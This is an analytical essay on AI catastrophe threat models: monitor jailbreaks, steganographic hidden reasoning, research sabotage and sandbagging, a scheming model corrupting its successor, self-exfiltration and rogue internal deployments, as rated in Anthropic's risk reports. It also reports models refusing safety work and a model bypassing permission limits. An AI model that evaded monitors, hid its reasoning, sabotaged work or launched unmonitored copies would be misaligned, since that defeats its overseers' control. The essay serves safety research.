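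### What each kind of failure requires

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model disregard its training or instructions. The monitor is usually a model too, so a user or the AI it watches might find one that makes it approve everything. The jailbreak would have to keep working until the harmful plan was complete, across many kinds of task and any updates to the monitor. The company would also have to rely almost entirely on that monitor. If people read even a small random sample of the transcripts it had approved, thousands of openly harmful actions would probably not go unnoticed for long.

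Today's models do much of their thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it. An AI might hide its reasoning from the monitor by planning in a code that looks like ordinary text, a practice called steganography. Shlegeris imagines an AI that does nearly all the intellectual work of a catastrophe this way. It would have to fit long, difficult reasoning into the code without spoiling its visible work, and any other copies it needed would have to understand the code. Its actions would also have to look harmless, because a secret plan for a war has no effect until the AI sends a message or changes a document, and the monitor can read those.

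Monitors would still miss considerably more sabotage if they couldn't read an agent's reasoning. In *RSI Control*, Zhou and Sehwag (2026) instructed AI agents to sabotage the training of other models and tested how well monitors caught them. For the two agents whose reasoning was readable, monitors that saw only the agents' actions and messages caught 64% to 87% of the successful sabotage. Monitors that could also read the reasoning caught 91% to 99%. In both cases, the monitors wrongly flagged about 2% of honest runs.

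Slight biases in a model's outputs could cause a catastrophe without a jailbreak or a secret code. Shlegeris's examples are a popular companion chatbot that slowly shifts public opinion, a model whose carefully chosen errors in intelligence analyses lead the CIA to recommend a foolish war, and a model that sabotages safety research until its developer believes that unsafe models are safe. Each output has to be one that an honest model might have produced, the biases have to point in the same direction, and the people who rely on the model must lack another source that would correct them.

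A company might detect such a bias by comparing many outputs, even if it could never prove that any one of them was dishonest. Suppose honest translators choose the more hostile of two defensible words 50% of the time, and a scheming model does so 52% of the time. Over 100 choices, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so nobody would notice the bias. Over 10,000 choices, chance moves it by only about half a point, so a two-point bias would be easy to see. But this works only if the company knows how honest translators would have handled the same messages, which it could learn by paying people to translate a few thousand of them. For advice about a war, or for research on a new kind of AI, nobody has thousands of honest answers to compare.

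### Sabotage and side effects

In a Redwood Research post on ranking threats, Greenblatt classifies the same cases by what the AI does. An AI that stays within the company's security rules can still cause harm by sabotaging work that matters for AI risk, or through side effects unrelated to the quality of its work. Leaving a subtle weakness in security software it was asked to write would be sabotage. The AI could instead write excellent software while persuading its human colleagues to disregard safety concerns, which would be a harmful side effect.

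An AI can sabotage its work to make it useless, either by sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than it can) or by introducing subtle mistakes. It can also sabotage its work to produce a particular result, such as a hidden flaw in the next model. Greenblatt ranks getting useful, unsabotaged work out of AIs just below preventing rogue internal deployments. He is less worried about side effects. He thinks terrorism or hacking should be fairly easy to catch if a company monitors its AIs reasonably well and the AIs aren't hiding their reasoning. He considers diffuse influence over people the side effect most likely to get past reasonable checks, but doesn't treat it as urgent.

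Recent evidence supports his concern about sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert human researcher stood in for a scheming AI. The researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a different main conclusion. The 25 auditors could see the full record of each project they reviewed, use AI assistants and run their own experiments. They had 90 minutes of working time per project and knew that each had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

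The auditors did little better than guessing. When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score only 59% of the time. The auditors fully identified a specific flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have done so, and 16 of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any auditor. Finding one flaw didn't reliably lead them to the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but nobody found the other two. The best AI auditors probably did better. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, although it could not run experiments.

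The saboteur in this study had the unusual advantage of knowing the honest result before planning how to change it. One person did all the sabotage, so another saboteur's work might be easier or harder to detect. The auditors also had an advantage, since they knew that sabotage was common. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the auditors' alarms would be correct.

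A research project can reach a false conclusion through a handful of bad choices, which is a problem for Shlegeris's argument. The company may then get only one chance to catch the AI, and a poor one, when it reviews the whole project. More reviewers help. On a score that gave half credit for a partly correct diagnosis, a single human audit averaged 22%, the best answers from two audits reached 34%, and the best from all the audits of a project reached 47%. Those gains depend on someone being able to tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones, which the auditors often couldn't do with confidence.

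### An AI that corrupts its successor

The hardest case for Shlegeris is the exception that he and Hebbar both raised, an AI that makes its successor misaligned.

Suppose a company uses Model A, which is secretly scheming, to help train Model B. The company isn't sure it can trust Model A, so it monitors everything Model A does. Model A still gets a few harmful actions past the monitor. It might tamper with training data or code, or propose a flawed plan for aligning Model B and defend the plan when people question it. Model B comes out of training with aims the company would reject.

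The company then writes a safety case for Model B, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. A safety case can rest on control, by showing that the safeguards would stop the model even if it had bad aims, but this one rests on alignment. Because of what Model A did, it wrongly concludes that Model B has good aims. The company runs Model B only in authorised settings, with all the safety measures it believes a trustworthy model needs. Model B then does the long, difficult work of gaining power.

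No rogue deployment occurs. Model A causes the catastrophe with a few actions, and Model B carries out the thousands that Shlegeris's first premise requires. The company has many chances to notice Model B's actions but uses them poorly because it has decided to trust Model B. In the earlier calculation, an AI had a 36% chance of going unnoticed if its rogue deployment cut the chance of catching each later action to a tenth of its original value. Misplaced trust in Model B could have the same effect.

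The access that Model A needs is already common. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor agents and assess the alignment of new models. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a risk classification, lists "successor system manipulation" as a separate category. Such manipulation is concerning partly because corrupted training data can affect several generations of models, with the damage growing over time.

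### Would corrupting a successor be hard too?

A defender of Shlegeris's argument could reply that this route is also difficult. A comment on Greenblatt's Redwood Research post points out that a company has plenty of time to find harmful training data before training a model on it. Any change the data caused would then have to survive the rest of training, and the new model would have to pass its tests. To produce a successor that shared its aims, and not just a defective one, Model A would also have to solve much of the alignment problem for itself.

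None of this supplies the general reason that Hebbar found missing. The obstacles could be more serious at some companies than at others, because they depend on how carefully a company checks its data, how much of the training Model A can influence and how capable Model A is. A general argument would have to show that the obstacles are always serious, as human resistance arguably is for an AI that tries to seize power directly.

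Experiments so far suggest that planting a goal is difficult but possible. Zhou and Sehwag, of Scale AI, told agents built on six leading models to plant a property in a smaller model, or in material used to train one, while completing an ordinary training task. Most of the properties were harmless stand-ins, such as a preference for Sichuan food. The agents succeeded without noticeably harming the main task in 36% of 374 runs. The success rate was 45% when the property was a change in ability, but 20% when it was a goal that the new model was supposed to pursue in unfamiliar situations.

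The difference gives some support to the reply, since a lasting goal is what a scheming AI would most want to pass on. But the successors were tiny by current standards, and each agent worked on only one stage of training. In a real company, later stages might remove the planted goal or give the saboteur more chances to reinforce it. The experiment also measured only what the agents could do when told to, and an AI capable of corrupting its successor would not be a threat if it never wanted to do so.

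The evidence about what models choose to do is more reassuring but weaker. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety work. They found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help. The researchers warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught. The newer Claude models could also distinguish these test scenarios from real use when asked. Companies have since replaced all four models with more capable ones.

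A company's last opportunity to catch a problem is to examine the successor itself before deploying it. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, then gave them and two harmless versions to a human auditor working with an automated one. The human auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models, because the evidence was lost when it summarized thousands of transcripts.

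This is good evidence that Anthropic would catch a successor that was open about its aims. But a competent Model A would presumably try to produce one that hid them, and Treutlein and colleagues leave that case to future work, so Hebbar's objection still stands. The successor route has real obstacles, but nobody has shown that they would stop an AI as capable as the ones companies now use to build new models.

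### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario of this kind. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human and has aims of its own. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is already trusting it with more and more responsibility and will let it design the next model. Weaker AIs check every line of its code. Tests eventually produce inconclusive evidence that it is sabotaging alignment research.

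A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow the company's rules. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally with the monitoring system still in place, and gives the model more authority as it proves useful. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials and gains power mostly by working within existing institutions.

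This catastrophe involves no rogue deployment, at least until people lose control. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people could plausibly have kept control, and the decisive steps before then happen in runs that OpenBrain has authorised and is monitoring. By then, Agent-5 is already trying to sabotage the monitoring. By mid-2028 the monitoring is still nominally running but "completely subverted", so a strict reader might say the safety measures are now absent. If so, the rogue deployment begins after the outcome has largely been decided.

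OpenBrain's safeguards raise the alarm, but the people in charge decide to continue, a failure that none of Shlegeris's three possibilities quite describes. His definition covers this case because it includes measures that fail to prevent a catastrophe as well as measures that fail to detect one. But his argument from the number of actions depends on people stopping an AI once they catch it, and competition may make that less likely. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario, OpenBrain has two strong rivals only one month behind, so a pause would put its lead at even greater risk.

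*AI 2027* is a story, so it can show that this route is coherent but not that it is likely. It also doesn't contradict Shlegeris's claim about AIs that are not wildly superhuman, because Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at about 60 times human speed and Agent-5 is far more capable.

### Catastrophes with no scheming AI

A company could also deploy a dangerous successor even if the earlier model had no hidden aims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is not scheming. Much of this work consists of judgements that people cannot reliably check, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a larger one. Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.

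Combining the results creates another problem, because ten papers that each find the next model safe may all depend on the same mistaken assumption and so be weaker evidence than they appear. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share such mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually correct the error, but here the company might discover it only after deploying a misaligned model. Bowkis and colleagues therefore give a reason to check the argument for a successor's safety even if the company is certain that no current model is sabotaging it.

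Customers can also cause a catastrophe through ordinary access, while the developer's safeguards cover every conversation. The plan may take thousands of actions, but most of them could happen where the developer can't see them. For example, someone who got advice on a biological weapon would do the rest of the work in a laboratory. The developer's chances to intervene depend on how much of the plan needs the model, and a long plan might need it only briefly.

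Privacy promises can reduce those chances further, as Shlegeris warned, because a company that keeps no record of conversations cannot connect one person's repeated attempts to get around a model's refusals. Checking customers' identities would make it harder for banned customers to open new accounts, and would let the company reserve its riskiest capabilities for people it had vetted.

Identity checks and weaker privacy both burden innocent customers. A law firm or hospital may need confidentiality before it can use a model at all, and identity checks exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Shlegeris acknowledges that many of Greenblatt's proposed measures against AI-assisted bioterrorism would require policies that might be controversial. A company might reduce the burden by promising strict privacy for weaker models and withholding it only for models that could contribute to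 a catastrophe. That would still affect many customers, because the most capable models are often the ones they most want.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could slowly and permanently lose control of society without any AI deliberately seeking power. This is even less like an attacker getting past a monitor. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for work has been about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AIs did most of the work more cheaply, people would lose much of their income and bargaining power, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens.

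Each loss could make the others harder to reverse. For example, voters might push for laws to protect jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use their wealth to influence legislators and public opinion. Firms that kept people in charge would tend to lose business to firms that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

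In Shlegeris's scheme, this would be a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, but counting actions barely helps in estimating how likely it is. A monitor should not flag an AI for doing an accountant's job well, even if a million other AIs are doing the same. People would have years to notice what was happening, but it would be hard to get enough of them to act together while they still had the power to.

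Whether they would do so is one of the main uncertainties. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques gradual scenarios and examines this one in detail, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect this, since competition punishes anyone who slows down alone. But large numbers of people losing their livelihoods might force governments to slow down together, and the scenario only happens if governments fail to do so before the loss of power becomes irreversible.

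## Do the threats that developers list divide as the argument predicts?

If Shlegeris's argument is right, then on any list of ways an AI could prepare a catastrophe, the rogue deployments should take only a few actions to start, none of them brilliant, and most of the other routes should take many. Anthropic has published several versions of such a list in its risk reports. The early versions rate each threat by how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard its hardest act would be, which is close to what is needed to test the prediction.

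### The nine pathways of October 2025

In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) considered whether misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a later catastrophe. The company analysed nine risk pathways, which are intermediate bad outcomes that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a hidden weakness in the company's code that a later model could exploit. Anthropic expected the overwhelming majority of the risk to come through these nine pathways or similar ones.

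Anthropic rated each pathway for frequency (how often the model would need to misbehave) and complexity (how difficult the hardest single action would be). It also graded its reasons to think Opus 4 would not cause a catastrophe this way. Two of these reasons apply to every pathway: evidence that the model is not inclined to do such things, and the chance that monitoring would catch it. In the table, the second column applies Shlegeris's definition, and the ratings are Anthropic's.

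| Pathway | Rogue deployment? | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of inclination | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | No | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | No | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, to help future misaligned models | No | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
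| Poisoning the training data of future models | No | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage the developer | No | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | **Yes** | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | **Yes** | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | No | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
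| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | No | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

The frequency ratings don't divide as the argument predicts. Self-exfiltration is rated low, as predicted, but persistent rogue internal deployment is rated moderate. Of the other seven pathways, two are rated high, one moderate, one varies and three are low. Three of the four pathways rated low therefore involve no rogue deployment, and a reader couldn't identify the two rogue deployments from the frequency ratings alone. The complexity ratings look worse for Shlegeris's argument, because both rogue deployments are rated high.

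### What the ratings count

Some of the mismatch arises because Anthropic's two ratings cover different stages. It rated self-exfiltration as low frequency because getting the weights out would probably take a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions. That rating leaves out the work of keeping the escaped copy running undetected, which would take sustained effort at tasks near or beyond Opus 4's limits. The moderate rating for the internal deployment includes the continuing effort to do something useful without being noticed. If Anthropic had rated only the launch in both cases, it might well have rated the internal deployment low too.

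The high complexity also depends on the company's defences. Shlegeris's estimate of twenty lines of code was for a model with direct access to its weights and to chips. Anthropic protected its weights by limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to approve access. The company thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get the weights out without being stopped. Opus 4 was also fairly weak and often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. A launch that was very hard for it might be routine for a model released a year later.

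METR drew the same distinction between starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one when it assessed four AI companies in early 2026.

The three low-frequency pathways without a rogue deployment are harder to explain away, but they are not equally good counterexamples. A leak needs neither many actions nor much skill. Anthropic was less able to rule out leaks than any other pathway, but it considered them the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. A leak would raise the risk by weakening Anthropic relative to its competitors, assuming that the company's work makes a catastrophe less likely. Much else would have to go wrong before a leak led to a war or a seizure of power.

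Hidden weaknesses in code also wouldn't cause a catastrophe by themselves. After one model inserts them, a later model has to find them and use them to break into the company's systems. The later model might well use them to start a rogue deployment, so this pathway could be the first step toward a rogue deployment rather than an alternative to one.

Targeted sabotage is the best counterexample. A model could tamper with a few well-chosen experiments to reverse their results and mislead the company's safety researchers, much as Model A did when it corrupted its successor. Anthropic rated this as highly complex, partly because the company tries not to rely too heavily on any one experiment. It also thought that people could undo most of the damage if they caught it reasonably quickly. But the category isn't limited to sanctioned deployments, because Anthropic also includes any rogue deployment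 that lasts less than a few days.

More generally, the ratings cannot test Shlegeris's premise that a catastrophe takes many actions, because the pathways are only preparatory steps. The low ratings for code weaknesses and self-exfiltration do not count what later models do with the weaknesses or what the escaped copy does to gain power, so a catastrophe that began with either might still take thousands of actions. The ratings do show that an AI might be able to prepare a catastrophe in a few actions without starting a rogue deployment, which is what worried Hebbar.

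The list also covers only part of Shlegeris's classification, because Anthropic excluded threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role. The ratings therefore don't cover spies, hackers or executives who want an unmonitored copy of the model. The company also had no confident ranking of the pathways by expected harm, so its list doesn't support the claim that rogue deployments are the most dangerous.

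### Why many actions helped Anthropic less than expected

Anthropic's October 2025 assessment was nearly the reverse of what the argument predicts. If every bad action is another chance to catch the AI, monitoring should be most reassuring against pathways that take many bad actions. Yet Anthropic called its odds of detecting self-exfiltration, which takes few actions to launch, a strong reason for reassurance, and rated monitoring as weak against diffuse sandbagging, which takes a great many.

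The difference is how suspicious each action looks. Copying weights to an outside server has no innocent explanation, but a model that writes slightly worse code than it could may have made a mistake. Anthropic also warned that a model might sandbag without writing any reasoning about it, so the monitor would have nothing to detect. This is the kind of shared blind spot Collman meant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an escape takes five actions and the company has a 40% chance of catching each one. The model would go unnoticed about 8% of the time. If a sandbagging campaign takes 10,000 actions and the company has a one in 100,000 chance of catching each, the model would go unnoticed about 90% of the time. The argument from the number of actions works only if the chance of catching each action is similar for both routes, and Anthropic's ratings suggest that it can be very different.

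When a pathway required frequent misbehavior, Anthropic had a better chance of learning what the model was like before relying on it, even if it had little chance of catching the model in the act. A model that misbehaved often, in many unrelated situations, would need fairly consistent bad aims, which Anthropic expected its tests to reveal. Anthropic therefore took strong reassurance about the two high-frequency pathways and data poisoning from the model's apparent lack of inclination to misbehave. It took only moderate reassurance about each low-frequency pathway, because a model with no lasting aims might still do something terrible once, in an unusual situation.

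This is less reassuring if the model is scheming, because a scheming AI would try to behave well in tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that each of the nine pathways added little to the catastrophic risk from Opus 4. But METR thought the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that might not become obvious in Anthropic's evaluations. It considered this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, though the second reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

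### Nine pathways, then eight, six and eight again

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers eight pathways for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Its section on sabotage is nearly identical to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model. The new report drops leaks. In October, Anthropic thought leaks were the most likely of the nine pathways to cause a significant incident, but expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways. The other eight kept their frequency and complexity ratings, although Anthropic added that an escaped model would need to misbehave with moderate frequency to keep itself running. This brings the ratings for self-exfiltration and the internal deployment closer together once both include what happens after the launch.

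Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, shortened the list to six pathways. Only selected customers could use that model, so Anthropic left out sabotage at other AI developers and in governments. The summary table also no longer labels the pathways by frequency and complexity, though the text still discusses both for some of them. Nobody can therefore repeat the comparison exactly for Mythos Preview.

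By August the two missing pathways were back, according to Mowshowitz. This is likely because Anthropic had made a newer model, Claude Fable 5, generally available in June. In the system card for that release, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic noted that general availability created new pathways to harm.

So the length of the list depends partly on who can use the model. Leaving out governments in April removed one of the two high-frequency pathways, even though the ways an AI might mislead a government that relied on it had not changed. This is a reason not to give much weight to the exact proportions. But both rogue deployments appear in every version.

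A more basic disagreement concerns how much such a list can establish. Anthropic claims that these pathways, and others with similar causes and remedies, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk, but it doesn't claim that anyone understands all the ways a misaligned model could cause harm. In 2025, METR accepted a similar claim about the original nine pathways.

Mowshowitz does not accept it for the August list. He argues that if a company names eight threats and works out a defence against each, its success against those eight is poor evidence that it could handle a threat it had not thought of. He would find the eight more persuasive if the company had not prepared for them specifically. He also finds many of the pathways almost cartoonishly villainous, and points to incidents in 2026 in which much of the harm was incidental to the model's goal.

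His objection also affects the comparison with Shlegeris's argument. People may think first of pathways that involve a recognisable villainous act, such as escaping or planting a flaw, and more easily leave off slow harms made of many unremarkable actions. If so, the list would contain too few high-frequency pathways, and Shlegeris's prediction would look less accurate than it is.

### How the defences against rogue deployments changed

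Anthropic's confidence in its defences against both rogue deployments fell between October and April. The next table compares the two assessments.

| Reason for reassurance | October 2025, Claude Opus 4 | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-exfiltration** | | |
| The model is not inclined to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| The company would detect it | Strong | Weak |
| Security protects the weights | Moderate | Weak |
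| The model could not sustain itself outside | Moderate | Not listed |
| An escape would do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Persistent rogue internal deployment** | | |
| The model is not inclined to start one | Moderate | Weak |
| The model is not inclined to use one for harm | Not listed separately | Moderate |
| The model is not able enough | Moderate | Not listed |
| Monitoring would catch the launch | Weak | Weak |
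| Someone would notice the computing power | Weak | Weak |

The largest change is in the rating for detecting self-exfiltration, which fell from strong in October to weak in April. Some of the fall comes from a change in categories. The October rating took into account that an escaped model might arouse suspicion when it tried to rent computers or raise money, while the April rating was for monitoring inside the company. Anthropic had rated its internal monitoring for this pathway as moderate in February.

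Anthropic reported in April that it had improved its monitoring since releasing Opus 4.6, but its models had improved too. In October the company expected a model that tried to escape to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. In April it said only that Mythos Preview "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt".

The same monitor can be much less useful against a more capable model. Suppose that 10% of a model's escape attempts succeed, that the company notices 30% of the failures, and that it stops the model for good as soon as it notices one. The model then has about a 27% chance of escaping before the company notices a failed attempt. If half its attempts succeed, the chance rises to 77%, even though the company still notices 30% of the failures. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a high complexity rating offers only temporary protection.

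For the internal deployment, the important change was in the model's possible inclinations. Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles. Anthropic thought it at least somewhat plausible that the model would start a rogue deployment to get past a permission or usage limit. The company had no evidence that the model would then use the deployment for harm, and listed this as a separate reason for reassurance. In April, this was the only pathway for which Anthropic rated the model's lack of inclination as weak.

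The equivalent evidence about an escaped model is mixed. In tests, Opus 4 tried to escape only in unusual situations, after many turns of conversation had convinced it that escaping was the ethical choice. But when Anthropic tested how it would behave if it were already running on an outside server, it was very likely to pursue whatever goal its instructions there gave it, and seemed unlikely to delete itself or report its escape. This supports Shlegeris's view that getting past the safeguards once can be enough, since the model would not necessarily correct the situation itself.

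Anthropic similarly warned in both February and April that even one successful launch of a rogue internal deployment could have serious consequences. But it doesn't accept that a launch removes most later chances to catch the AI. A copy that runs for months has to get past safeguards the company hasn't built yet, and Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably couldn't act coherently and covertly for that long. It also thought automated monitoring was somewhat likely to catch at least one launch attempt before an AI made harmful use of a lasting rogue deployment.

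Anthropic also lost confidence about pathways that don't involve rogue deployments. In April, it no longer rated any reason for reassurance as strong for any pathway. Its confidence that the model was not inclined to sandbag or to poison training data had fallen from strong to moderate. Only the ratings for targeted sabotage and hidden weaknesses in code held up, with moderate reassurance from both lack of inclination and monitoring. Anthropic's position had changed least on these two low-frequency pathways, which also look most like exceptions to Shlegeris's argument.

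In both reports, Anthropic expected an escape to do little harm compared with most other pathways. It also suggested that the value of catching a model in the act might outweigh the damage from a successful escape. This is consistent with Greenblatt's view that a severe internal deployment would be worse than self-exfiltration. But Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's August argument on this point vague, and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2, an internal system, would be anything other than quite bad.

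### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall risk rating changed more slowly than its ratings of individual defences. The overall risk was "very low" but not negligible in October and February, and in April it was very low but higher than for previous models. Although Mythos Preview seemed to be Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, the company rated the risk higher because the model was more capable and worked more independently. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards would have to improve faster just to keep the risk low.

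The summary of the June system card at first gave the risk as "low", but on June 25 Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the rest of the document. In August, the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" and, as Axios reported, cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models could do.

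The change reflects greater uncertainty more than a new argument that the models are dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. He thinks "low" is the lowest rating it could reasonably have given and leans toward "medium" himself, though he notes that the terms aren't strictly defined. The rating also covers all the pathways together, so it doesn't show whether the risk from rogue deployments rose faster than the rest.

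The reasoning behind the August rating is closer to Shlegeris's division than the frequency ratings were. For most of the pathways, Anthropic argues that a model would have to plan or attempt the harm often enough for the company to catch it at least once and respond. It separately addresses self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment, which it treats as the most likely sources of irreversible harm. In April, Anthropic had already acknowledged that reviewing a model's work afterwards is unsuitable for irreversible actions. The company can't recall weights that have reached someone else's computers, whereas it can repeat a sabotaged experiment.

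## Where does the line between the two classes blur?

Redwood Research, Anthropic and METR define "rogue deployment" differently. They agree on the plainest case, in which an AI secretly starts a copy of itself that runs unmonitored on the company's chips for months. They differ on short runs, partial failures and runs that a person set up, so one organization's risk estimate may cover events that another would leave out.

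### Five tests

Shlegeris's test is whether the developer's safety measures are absent, but it doesn't specify how many must be missing. In the comments on his Redwood Research post, Collman assumed that a deployment would count as rogue if a single safety measure failed unnoticed while all the others worked. Someone, apparently Shlegeris himself, replied that it would not count unless the model had ended up running in a system with a fundamentally different architecture from the one the developer designed. The architecture is different if an employee runs the model through a homemade script that sends nothing to the monitor, but not if the transcripts still go to a monitor that happens to be broken.

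Greenblatt describes a rogue internal deployment in two ways in his Redwood Research post on ranking threats. He first describes it as an AI running in the company's datacentre with control measures disabled. Later, when ranking his priorities, he refers to instances that run "completely unmonitored and untracked by the developer". The second description is stricter, because an unmonitored AI may still appear in the company's records of what its chips are doing.

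Anthropic is concerned with an instance that the model itself launches, with reduced safeguards that let it operate unmonitored on the company's systems for a sustained period. The instance could be a second copy of the weights, or it could be a client with specially privileged access, meaning a program that sends requests to a copy the company is already running.

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This could mean that the agents lack both or that they lack at least one. METR also considered whether a rogue deployment could survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. The company would know about a deployment it was trying to shut down, so lacking permission must be enough to make a deployment rogue.

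### Seven borderline cases

Bold verdicts in the table are stated in the source or follow directly from one of its examples. The others are inferences from the source's wording. Greenblatt's column uses his stricter wording.

| Case | Safety measures absent (Shlegeris) | Different architecture (reply to Collman) | Completely unmonitored and untracked (Greenblatt) | Persistent, with reduced safeguards (Anthropic) | No human knowledge or permission (METR) |
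|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard is silently down while the rest work | Unclear | **No** | **No** | No | No |
| The monitor is running, but an AI fools it every time | **No** | No | No | No | No |
| An employee skips monitoring for convenience | **Yes** | Probably | Only if the company has no record of the run | No | Depends on whose permission counts |
| An authorised agent gains extra permissions | Probably not | No | No | Only if it then runs unmonitored for a sustained period | Probably not |
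| A hidden copy runs for two hours | **Yes** | Yes | Yes | **Rogue, but not persistent** | Yes |
| A stranger runs an open-weight model | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| The developer has no safeguards at all | Unclear | No | Only if the company has no record of the run | No | No |

Shlegeris's original wording is ambiguous when one safeguard is down, since "the safety measures are absent" could mean some of them or all of them. Greenblatt separates full rogue deployments from runs in which some measures are missing or weakened. Anthropic's and METR's definitions exclude the case because no model has launched anything, and people know about the agents and have approved them. Such a gap can last a long time. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with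 its bioweapon filters off*.

The definitions differ most on the employee who skips monitoring. Shlegeris explicitly includes people who skip safety steps out of laziness. Under the architecture test, the answer depends on the method, since writing a private script changes the system but using an exemption built into the company's standard software arguably doesn't. Greenblatt allows that people might run rogue internal deployments too, but a job that appears in the company's records is not untracked. Anthropic's pathway begins with an act by the model. METR's definition mentions human permission without specifying whose, and the employee has given it.

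Collman suggested a harder version, in which the employee believes the unauthorised run would be good for the world and can argue this convincingly to others. The respondent agreed that this was harder. If the employee persuades the managers, they may approve a run without the usual safeguards. That run would still be a rogue deployment under Shlegeris's wording, but not under METR's, because people know about it and permit it.

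Each verdict suits a different purpose. Shlegeris wants to know where a scheming AI could act while the developer has few chances to catch it, and a model in an unmonitored run has that freedom regardless of who approved the run. METR was assessing whether agents could start such a run by themselves, and a run that managers had approved would be little evidence of that ability.

An agent that gains extra permissions may still have a monitor reading everything it does. Suppose a company lets an agent edit one project, and the agent finds a way to edit all of them. If the company counts permission limits as a safety measure, this is another case of a single missing safeguard. Otherwise, no safety measure is missing. By Anthropic's definition, the extra permissions could matter more, because the agent might use them to set up a privileged client that no monitor covers.

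METR records this kind of behaviour separately, by scoring incidents for overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended) and deceptiveness (the steps it took to avoid detection). An agent could score highly on both without starting a rogue deployment, so a "no" in METR's column doesn't mean METR would consider the behaviour harmless.

### Why Anthropic files short runs under sabotage

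Four of the five tests set no minimum duration for a rogue deployment. Shlegeris's example of a small one lasts an hour. In a footnote in both its October 2025 and April 2026 reports, Anthropic calls rogue deployments that last less than a few days "transient" and treats them as part of another pathway, targeted sabotage of safety research.

The footnote gives no reason, but the way Anthropic built its list suggests one. The company grouped outcomes that the same defences could address. Some of its defences against a persistent rogue deployment need time to work, so they are not much use against a copy that finishes in two hours. Anthropic expects a long-running process to keep becoming visible to the user whose permissions the model used to launch it. It also hopes someone will notice the missing computing power, because chips that can run a model are scarce and many employees have reason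 to ask where they went.

The harm from a short rogue deployment would probably resemble targeted sabotage too. An unmonitored copy of the model running for two hours could plant a serious bug or tamper with an experiment, and the company could repair most of the damage if it found out soon enough.

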